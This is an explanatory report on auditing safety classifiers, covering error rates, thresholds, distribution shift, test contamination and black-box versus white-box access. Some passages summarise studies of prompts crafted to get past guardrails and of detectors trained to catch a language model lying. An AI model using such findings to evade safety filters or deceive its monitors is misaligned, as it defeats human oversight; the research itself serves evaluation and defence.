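# Independent evaluation of withheld safety classifiers and the alternatives to open release

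## Safety classifiers, their errors and the degrees of release

A safety classifier is a model that scores content, or a request to an AI system, for harmfulness. Companies also call these models guardrails, filters or moderation models. They help determine which comments appear under a newspaper article, which pictures a social network sends to its moderators and which questions a chatbot refuses. Many developers withhold the trained classifier, either to protect a product or to stop people from learning how to evade it. Outsiders cannot obtain a withheld classifier's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or run it on new data. The people who rely on it have, at best, accuracy figures that the developer measured on data the developer chose. Open release, meaning publication of the weights, is the most direct way to let others check those figures, but several other arrangements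 allow some checking.

### From an input to a decision

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free service that screens text and images, gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The service scores the frame between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories of harm, with 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for everything else. Each category also has a true-or-false flag, which is true for violence and false for graphic violence. A threshold, the score above which content counts as harmful, converts each score into a flag. The guide does not give the thresholds, but if the flags come from simple cut-offs, the threshold for violence must be below 0.86 and the one for graphic violence above 0.38.

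A company that builds on the service can ignore the flags and apply its own thresholds to the scores. OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals for the company's own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that custom thresholds may need recalibration because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

A score of 0.86 does not mean an 86% chance of harm. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a classifier for toxic comments from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective's scores also run from 0 to 1, but they don't measure how severe a comment is, what share of human readers would object to it, or how common toxicity is. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Researchers had to choose a threshold for counting a comment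 as toxic. They mostly chose it study by study, often without reporting it, and studies with different thresholds are in effect using different classifiers.

The word "harmful" also needs a definition. Most classifiers have their categories built in. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced PolicyLM in October, a small model that instead takes the operator's written policy as part of its input and returns a score for each category in it. For both kinds of classifier, the right answer is whatever a human labeller decided. *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), which draws on interviews with platforms and software vendors for the British communications regulator Ofcom, stresses that moderators' decisions are opinions, which can vary so much that statistical tests are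 needed to find the most likely "truth". Any accuracy figure measured against those decisions is subject to the same uncertainty.

### Where classifiers are used

The most familiar use is screening what people upload. The largest platforms handle billions of events a day, according to Winder and colleagues, far more than moderators could read. Perspective at its peak processed 500 million requests a day, some of them from the comment system of the *New York Times*. For images of child sexual abuse, platforms first use hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified. Hash matching cannot find new images, and *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that classifiers are used to find those. Google's Content Safety API, which OpenAI's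 *Build with child safety in mind* lists among the available tools, uses a classifier's score to set the order in which people review the material, so the score need not lead to deletion.

Classifiers also check a user's request before a chatbot answers it, and the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. The same classifier may do both checks, or there may be one for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models that companies offer over the internet have such filters built in.

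Classifiers are used in a third place, the training data, to remove harmful material before a new model can learn from it. Runway, which makes video generators, combines child-safety classifiers with hash matching to keep sexual content out of its training sets, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Errors here are hard to notice because nobody complains when a filter deletes a harmless sentence from a corpus of billions.

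The same classifier can be used on training data, inputs and outputs, and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, offers one for all three. This is convenient, but the same blind spot can then recur at every stage. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to grade the output of language models. If a developer does both, the model learns from text that Perspective let through, and then scores well on Perspective when it writes similar text.

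### Four outcomes and three rates

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts, and people later label every one of them: 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. The prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, is therefore 10%. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes | 900 |
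| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Ponak and colleagues recall a well-known false alarm from 1996, when residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet service AOL because four letters in the town's name triggered a profanity filter.

The rows give recall and the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 ÷ 100 = 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 ÷ 900 = 5%. The first column gives precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 80 ÷ 125 = 64%. More than a third of the flags are wrong despite the 5% false-positive rate, because harmless items far outnumber harmful ones. At a lower prevalence of harmful items, precision would fall further even if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

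Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor guide. In the example it is 93.5%, but a classifier that flags nothing would reach 90%.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Measuring precision requires checking the 125 flagged posts, which moderators may be doing anyway, while measuring recall requires searching the 875 unflagged posts for the 20 harmful ones. Users of a classifier therefore tend to know more about its false alarms than about its misses. For example, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes results from the company fal, an early tester of OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Fal reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images. This figure is a precision, so the number of abuse images that went unflagged could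 be small or large.

### Moving the threshold

The operator can change all of these rates without touching the model. Here is the same classifier on the same 1,000 posts at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
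| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 60% | 1% | 87% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 15 more harmful posts but adds 135 false alarms, or nine for each extra harmful post caught. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids 36 false alarms but misses 20 more harmful posts. The best setting depends on what happens after a post is flagged. A low threshold may be worth the extra work if a person reviews every flagged post, but probably isn't if a flag automatically closes an account. Rodriguez and colleagues want developers to publish performance figures partly because organisations need them to decide where to set the threshold and when to bring in human review.

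A single summary figure does not show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The commonly used F1 score balances precision and recall, and equals twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the misses and the false alarms. In the example, F1 is 0.71 at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.8, although the classifier misses twice as many harmful posts at 0.8. Winder and colleagues report that platforms and vendors aimed for balanced scores of this sort near 95%, but sometimes used models with scores in the 70s. A reader cannot work out from a score in the 70s alone how much harmful content gets through.

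Another summary is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the results at every possible threshold into one number, with 1 as the best value. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an area of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These figures are useful for seeing which category is weaker, but less useful for predicting the miss rate at the threshold a particular website uses. Outsiders cannot feasibly calculate the area for services that return no scores, as François and colleagues point out.

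Many operators use two thresholds. Most of the platforms and vendors that Winder and colleagues interviewed had an "unsure" band between the two and sent posts in that band to human moderators. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the classifier in the example would remove 69 posts outright, let 725 pass and refer 206 to moderators. If the moderators never erred, the whole system would have 5 misses and 9 false alarms, far better than the classifier alone at any single threshold in the table. But moderators would have made a fifth of the decisions, including all the difficult ones. Winder and colleagues warn that a developer could widen the band at will and claim a "100% moderation rate". In practice, the cost of moderators limits how wide the band can be.

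A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which moving a threshold cannot do. OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the number of correct flags stayed the same, precision would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The comparison doesn't show either tool's recall, because it doesn't count abusive images that both tools missed.

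### From nothing published to open weights

All of these calculations require one party to have both the classifier's outputs and a set of labelled items, as the developer does. The central question about a withheld classifier is who else can measure its performance on data the developer did not choose. The choice of data matters because real uploads may differ from the developer's test items, a difference called distribution shift.

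In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes the release of generative systems as a gradient from fully closed, through staged, hosted, API and downloadable access, to fully open. She treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision. For safety classifiers, it helps to distinguish seven degrees of release.

At the most closed degree of release, the developer publishes nothing about how well the classifier works. The detection of new child abuse images has been close to this. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a field that relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers, and they say that developers other than OpenAI publish no model cards. A developer that releases slightly more publishes only results, like the anonymised scores in the Ofcom study, which readers cannot match to a particular platform. The next degree is a model card, a structured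 document that covers a model's purpose, data, measured performance and limits. OpenAI (2026) published one for its CSAM classifier on 16 November. Outsiders can use a good card to judge how the developer ran its tests, but not to run tests themselves.

Use inside a product is the first degree of release that lets outsiders supply their own inputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for example, describes the safeguards that apply to requests in ChatGPT's image generator. The user sees only an image or a refusal, and cannot tell whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the image model itself. Query access removes this ambiguity because the user submits an input and sees the classifier's own output, though not its weights. OpenAI's moderation service works this way, as does Perspective, which will close on 31 December 2026 according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement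 and Transition Period*.

Vetted access is open to approved people or organisations under set conditions. OpenAI's CSAM classifier, which also has a model card, is available this way. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the classifier is free to organisations that apply and are approved. Applicants must be able to check what it flags and pass abuse material on to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. These terms are better suited to platforms that want to use the classifier than to researchers who want to test it.

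Users who pass vetting can still be given different levels of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns outside assessment of the most advanced AI systems, distinguishes black-box access (queries) from white-box access (weights, architecture and internal activations), with a grey area between them. It treats access to training data and internal documents as a separate category. An approved user of the CSAM classifier has black-box access, through an API. For advanced systems generally, even black-box access is at the developer's discretion.

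Open weights are the last degree of release. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a current example, a 3-billion-parameter classifier for text and images. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model on any data they may lawfully hold, at any threshold, without asking the developer. Solaiman still places downloadable systems one step short of fully open ones, because the developer may withhold the training data. Without that data, an outsider who measures high recall on a public test set cannot be sure that the classifier was not trained on the same items.

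## Why accuracy may not carry over to new data

Developers usually test a classifier on examples set aside from its training collection. These come from the same websites, period and labellers as the training examples, so a high score mainly shows that the classifier has learned that collection. How well its accuracy carries over to new data, known as generalisation, depends on how the new data differ. The content can change, for instance when people coin new slang. Harmful items can be rarer than they were in the test. Another platform can also have different rules about what counts as harmful.

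The people who run a classifier may not notice when its accuracy falls. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a drop from 95% to 80% produces no error signal, because true labels seldom arrive while the system is running. Operators can watch for changes in the pattern of scores without labels, but such a change doesn't show whether accuracy has changed too.

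### Changes in content

A classifier trained on older text has mostly seen "gammon" used to mean ham, but people now also use it as a political insult. The example comes from *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), which measured how unfamiliar words affect 20 language models and classifiers. In each of its 341 sentence pairs, the second sentence replaced one word with a recent coinage of the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%. Since the meaning stayed the same, every change implies that one of the two verdicts was wrong. However, coinages such as "doomscrolling" are not slurs, so the experiment measures how often new vocabulary changes a classifier's verdict, not how many new slurs it misses.

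For images, the big change in content was the arrival of AI-generated pictures. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, labelled about 10,000 images by hand, half of them from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated work, and ran eight classifiers on them. Four of the older classifiers had these F1 scores on sexual images:

| Classifier | Training images | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
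|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |

MultiHeaded's better score on the AI-generated half (last row) suggests that accuracy depends on the match between training and test images, not only on how hard the images are. The classifiers that did worse on AI-generated images often misclassified pictures in a painted style and grids of small pictures, both common in AI galleries. Some of the errors probably reflect disagreement about the right label, since the labellers agreed only moderately with each other.

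### Changes in prevalence

When harmful items become rarer, precision falls, and a short formula gives the size of the fall. Suppose a share p of all items is harmful. A classifier with recall r correctly flags a share r·p of all items, and with a false-positive rate f it wrongly flags a share f·(1 − p). This gives:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

*PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the same formula. Here is a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, applied to 100,000 items:

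| Prevalence | Harmful items | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

With the same classifier, one flag in eleven is wrong at a prevalence of 10%, but eleven in twelve are wrong at 0.1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) uses the same middle row for a hypothetical defence against deception, and calculates that at a prevalence of 0.1% the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% to bring precision back to about 47%. To keep precision the same when harm becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must also fall about tenfold. People tend to overlook the effect of prevalence, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

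The low prevalences in the table are realistic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. If the classifier in the table kept its recall and false-positive rate in both countries, its precision would be about 15% in Kenya and 61% in India.

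Some published figures carry over to new data better than others. A platform can combine a developer's recall and false-positive rate with its own prevalence of harmful items to estimate its own precision, but a published precision, F1 score or area under the precision-recall curve also reflects the prevalence in the developer's test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Saito and Rehmsmeier that summaries based on precision depend on prevalence, while those based on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, do not. The 72% precision that fal reported for OpenAI's CSAM classifier therefore applies only to fal's own mix of images.

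Even the figures that can carry over to a new platform assume that harmless items are as easy to recognise there as they were in the test. They were not easy to recognise on Twitter. Offensive tweets that attacked no particular group were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and they made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest. A test set with few such borderline items would give a false-positive rate that is too low.

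A classifier's score can also fall because hateful posts have become rarer, even if their language hasn't changed. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. They suggest that models rely on outdated associations between words and meanings. But one model they tested, FLAN-T5-small, never identified a hateful post. If it labelled everything harmless, its scores imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% to about 29%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's recall was about 81% in both years, and its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. Most of the fall in F1 would then come from the lower share of hateful posts, and only a small part from changes in language.

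Test sets with too many harmful items can be just as misleading. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a Polish safety classifier on a public test set in which 97% of the items count as crime. A classifier that labelled every item as crime, and used no other category, would reach an F1 score of 0.91 pooled across all categories. When they set their thresholds on the same data, their classifier flagged crime in every safe text.

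### Changes in the definition of harm

Two platforms can disagree about whether the same picture is safe. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from 62 pairs of images. Each pair had an unsafe picture and a copy they had edited to remove the problem, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators labelled the same images under five written policies. None of the images were unsafe under the most permissive policy, and 59% were unsafe under the strictest. A picture of a couple embracing is unsafe under the strictest policy, and even a picture of self-harm is safe under the most permissive one.

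The researchers then trained a general-purpose vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. Training on the strictest policy raised its F1 score on that policy from 70 to 84 (out of 100), but changed its scores on the other four by no more than about seven points. Training on the second-strictest policy raised its score on that policy by three points and lowered its score on the strictest by twelve. After conventional training on the most permissive policy, the model called every picture safe, which was always right under that policy but useless under the others. The researchers deliberately made the strictest and most permissive policies odd, so accuracy would probably fall less between two ordinary platforms.

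The same researchers tested QwenGuard-7B, a downloadable image classifier, against the general-purpose model:

| Test | QwenGuard-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained on QwenGuard's data by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGuard's own benchmark | 84.6 | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench | 43.6 | 41.7 | 62.4 |
| Average over the five policies | 32.8 | 48.7 | 45.6 |

QwenGuard leads by 27 points on its own benchmark and by two on UnsafeBench, but trails by 16 when the policy varies. Unfamiliar images are unlikely to be the main reason, because the images in the policy test derive from the test set of the project behind QwenGuard. The last column also shows that training data alone do not determine how well accuracy carries over, since a different training method on the same data gave a lower score on QwenGuard's benchmark and higher scores on the other tests.

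These results also update the 2024 findings of Qu and colleagues. Two newer specialised classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma2, scored 22.7 and 47.3 on UnsafeBench, below the 56.5 of GLM-4V-9B, a general-purpose model. Piao and colleagues' own classifier scored 72.2. Some of the low scores may reflect differences in how harm is defined more than differences in ability. QwenGuard scored 74 on shocking images but 4 on spam, which many safety policies do not treat as a harm.

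### How contamination hides the problem

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of unfamiliar items right and nearly all of the items it trained on. If half of a public test set was in its training data, it will score about 90%, and an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone how much of it comes from memorisation. Anyone who collects public data for training may collect the test as well, so a test written by someone other than the developer does not necessarily measure generalisation.

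Górski and colleagues found test data in their own training set. They had assembled 26,248 training texts, mostly from public Polish collections, and an audit showed that these included 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a public safety test. The test files had gone in as an ordinary source, not through a web crawl. The researchers stopped using PL-Guard as a test and reported the overlap.

Developers can also inherit contamination, because many classifiers start from a general language model that another company trained. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some reproduced complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. It proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong. The adjusted score is a conservative estimate, because the model might have answered some leaked items correctly anyway.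 In the example above, the adjusted score would be 40%, although the classifier's real accuracy on unfamiliar items is 80%.

A test can become less informative when developers use it to choose a model, even if none of its items leak into the training data. Górski and colleagues confirmed that their training pool contained no exact copy of the 520 items in their main test, but they had used that test to choose their best model. On that test, their model beat a rival classifier, Bielik Guard, by a small margin in pooled F1. On four other public tests that neither team had used to select a model, each classifier scored higher on two.

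### Downloadable classifiers on unfamiliar data

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable classifiers on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were newly written. All nine models in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%.

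For some models these figures exaggerate the change. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a classifier that rarely flags anything scores lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Young also reports each model's overall results on harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate its recall on each set. Recall on the new prompts is a range because the results for the 10 harmless ones are unknown.

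| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

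The three classifiers that did best on public prompts lost between 30 and 60 points of recall on the new ones. The other three lost little or nothing, and the 26-point fall in LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. Contamination could explain this pattern, since a model trained on the public prompts would have an advantage only on those prompts. A simpler explanation also fits: the new prompts were hard for every classifier, and those with higher recall had further to fall. Young accepts that the data cannot prove contamination. There were also few new prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. They came from the study itself, which may have favoured prompts likely to get past the classifiers.

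In a larger experiment, reported in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) kept the definition of harm constant by relabelling 32,460 conversations from nine datasets under one scheme. Three language models labelled each conversation, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The researchers then trained existing classifiers on seven of the datasets and tested them on set-aside items from those seven and on the other two datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 score fell from 91.3 on the set-aside items to 36.9 on the two new datasets, and LlamaGuard3-8B's fell from 90.5 to 66.1.

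Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell only from 89.0% on the familiar datasets to 81.5% on the held-back ones. The published scores imply that more than half of the familiar items were harmful, compared with less than a quarter of the held-back items, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored at least 76% on the held-back data. The lower share of harmful items cannot explain the whole fall in F1, because the same scores imply that Qwen3Guard-8B's recall dropped from at least 84% to at most about 35%. Mo and colleagues caution that they tested only a change of source, and that new languages, new media and new kinds of threat could have other effects.

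The choice of test data can decide which classifier looks better. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024) compared Perspective with HateXplain, an academic classifier, on labelled social media posts. Their precision was almost equal, at 79% and 78%, but Perspective found only 13% of the hateful posts, while HateXplain found 78%. Ofcom's short summary, *How accurate are online hate speech detection tools?* (2024), adds that for hate against certain ethnic groups, Perspective did no better than guessing on these posts. HateXplain had an advantage because the test posts came from the same collection as its training data, and the regulator warned that Perspective might do far better on other data.

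Later that year Tonneau and colleagues compared Perspective with open classifiers on random tweets. Perspective had the best average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) in seven of eight languages. In French it scored 37.7% against 16.0% for the best open classifier, but in English the gap was only 10.1% to 9.0%. In Nigeria, an open classifier that researchers had trained for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, while Perspective scored 8.6%.

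Across all the models tested, average precision was 87.2% on a set of short constructed examples, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of the decline is because hate is rarer in the random tweets, where a classifier that ranked tweets at random would score only about 0.7%. Content also matters, because political hate is common on Twitter but rare in academic datasets. The classifiers did better in places where the groups researchers had studied matched the groups people actually attacked. The country results are rough because the samples contained few hateful tweets, only 31 for Kenya.

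### From open classifiers to a withheld one

These tests found large drops in performance, including in well-known classifiers with excellent scores on public data. The drops varied so much that their average would be a poor prediction for an untested classifier. Recall fell by between zero and about 60 points on Young's new prompts, and F1 fell by 24 to 54 points among the conventional classifiers on Mo and colleagues' held-back datasets.

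A withheld classifier's score on a public test would not much narrow the range of accuracy to expect on new data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared their 20 models' ranks on four standard hate-speech tests with their ranks on the dated Reddit posts. The correlations were slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, but all were compatible with zero, so a model's rank on the standard tests did little to predict its rank on the dated posts.

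Some withheld classifiers may do better than the open ones. A platform can train a classifier on its own traffic, so the training data resemble the data the classifier will be used on. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that private models may outperform the public ones they tested. Platforms can also use a person's posting history and the surrounding conversation, which outside researchers usually lack. Perspective, whose weights outsiders cannot obtain, did comparatively well on real tweets. The published tests may also overstate how much accuracy falls in ordinary use, because researchers often choose difficult shifts, such as policies that ban kissing. But a classifier trained on one platform's traffic may lose that advantage if it is sold to another platform, and outsiders cannot check a withheld training set for contamination.

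If the developer publishes recall and the false-positive rate, an outsider can at least calculate how precision would change if either got worse on a new platform. At Twitter's average prevalence of 0.7%, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of about 39%. If the false-positive rate doubles on the new platform, precision falls to 24%. Halving recall has the same effect on precision, but the classifier also misses 55% of the harmful items instead of 10%. Somebody has to run the classifier on labelled items from the new platform to find out which case applies.

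## What withholding prevents, and why developers withhold

Anyone who has a classifier's weights can easily run it on new data. For *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three published classifiers on about 34,000 harmless photographs with one consumer graphics card. These classifiers flag pictures as "not safe for work" (NSFW), mostly for sexual content. Outsiders can run the same test on a withheld classifier only if the developer lets them submit the pictures, and some other tests are impossible even then.

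### What the weights make possible

Since all the photographs were harmless, every flag was a false alarm. Two of the collections showed people: GCC, which consists of captioned pictures from the web, and MSCOCO, which shows everyday scenes. These were the false-positive rates for pictures of women and men, as judged by appearance:

| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
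|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier has a gap between women and men of 18 points on one collection and 4 on the other. It made one false alarm on 11,685 pictures without people. A developer could truthfully publish any one of these results alone, and each would give readers a very different impression of the classifier.

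For two of the classifiers, a score above 0.7 counted as a flag. An evaluator can recalculate the table for any other threshold with the weights, but not by seeing only whether a product blocked a picture.

The weights can also help explain errors. Leu and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of a picture that contributed most to a flag, and women's faces stood out for all three classifiers. In one picture, CLIP-classifier reacted to a woman's face although the man beside her showed far more skin. CLIP-distance also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

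But the researchers could not fully trace these errors to their causes. CLIP-distance compares each picture with 17 concepts that its developers have not disclosed, and the researchers could only guess that some of these concepts resemble those foods. They also could not explain why two of the classifiers had their highest false-positive rates on pictures of children. The cause may be the training images, about which the developers published little.

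According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), how far an investigator can trace an error depends mainly on what they can access. The model's owner has the weights and the training data. A platform that rents the model has its own logs of inputs and outputs. An outside regulator typically has only inputs and outputs, and needs the owner's cooperation for anything more.

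Evaluators checking for contamination need the training data, even if they have the weights. Górski and colleagues found the leaked test items in their own training set because they could search it.

Finally, a saved copy of the weights lets people rerun the same version years later. Once Perspective closes, outsiders won't be able to repeat the measurements in papers that used it or score new comments with the same model. A similar problem can arise with a classifier that stays online if its developer replaces the model, as OpenAI plans to keep doing with its moderation service. With the old weights, a tester can also check a repair by running both versions on the same items to see whether a known fault is gone.

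### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts tests by the kind of access the tester has. Black-box access allows only queries. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, and lets the tester train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. A tester can have one kind without another. Leu and colleagues, for example, had the weights but little information about the training data.

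Applied to safety classifiers, the scheme gives roughly this list:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Measure recall and the false-positive rate on new data | Queries |
| Compare error rates between groups of people | Queries, and items labelled by group |
| Try other thresholds | Queries that return scores |
| Find the part of an input that caused an error | Many queries for an estimate, internals for other methods |
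| Search efficiently for unusual failures | Weights |
| Rerun the same version years later | A stored copy of the weights |
| Look for test items in the training data | The training data |
| Trace an error to a choice the developer made | Training data and documents |

Testers can therefore measure error rates with queries alone, if the developer allows enough of them and the testers may lawfully send the data. Queries can also help explain a classifier's outputs. For two of the three NSFW classifiers, Leu and colleagues made their heat maps by hiding random parts of a picture and recording how the output changed, which does not require the weights. But Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often misleading. They add that testers can't study a product's filters separately by querying the complete product.

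Critics of relying on black-box access mainly object that testers find only the failures they think to look for. The number of possible inputs is vast, so rare failures are easy to miss. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers on the tested cases without fixing the underlying fault. A weak audit may then do harm by giving the public and regulators unwarranted confidence in the system.

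*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Its main argument is that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor can't tell from these alone how the finished model behaves. Querying the model provides direct evidence. The paper compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component.

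Black-box tests have practical advantages too. Developers don't have to reveal trade secrets or private data, and auditors can use the same test on classifiers with different designs, or repeat it after a developer changes the design. Auditors can also try situations that have not yet occurred. Cen and Alur accept that such tests cannot show what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, why the model got a particular case wrong or how to fix it.

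The two papers hardly conflict on error rates. A platform can measure how many harmful posts a classifier misses by querying it with labelled posts, without access to its weights. Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is strongest for finding rare failures and explaining why a classifier fails.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much an auditor gains from more queries and from seeing a classifier's internals. In one experiment, they trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups differently to varying degrees. An automated auditor then estimated the difference in the average prediction for the two groups. Unless the auditor was a very small program, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible difference is 1. Seeing the classifier's internals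 reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference depends only on outputs, and more outputs give a better estimate of an average. Recall and the false-positive rate are also averages of this kind.

In another experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at telling false answers from honest ones, however many queries it made. When it could see all the classifier's internals, it scored about 0.69 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

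This result qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, although they listed manipulation as a problem for future work. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer does not depend on the developer for honest answers, but they would still have to trust that the developer's product uses the same weights.

Deeper access can sometimes substitute for data. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when a language model was lying. A detector trained on 100 conversations with access to one of the model's internal layers scored 0.92, slightly better than one trained on 3,000 conversations without access to any internals (0.90). With full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on other kinds, and on some of those, more access made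 them worse. The classifiers in the first two experiments were tiny, with five input features, so the exact trade-offs probably don't apply to a commercial safety classifier.

Recent proposals for the most advanced AI systems combine the two positions. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats black-box access as the minimum and says high-stakes questions may require more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests black-box access for a minor model update, and access to some internals and substantial information for a much more capable release. A similar rule for classifiers might reserve white-box tests for those whose errors do the most damage.

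### The risk of evasion

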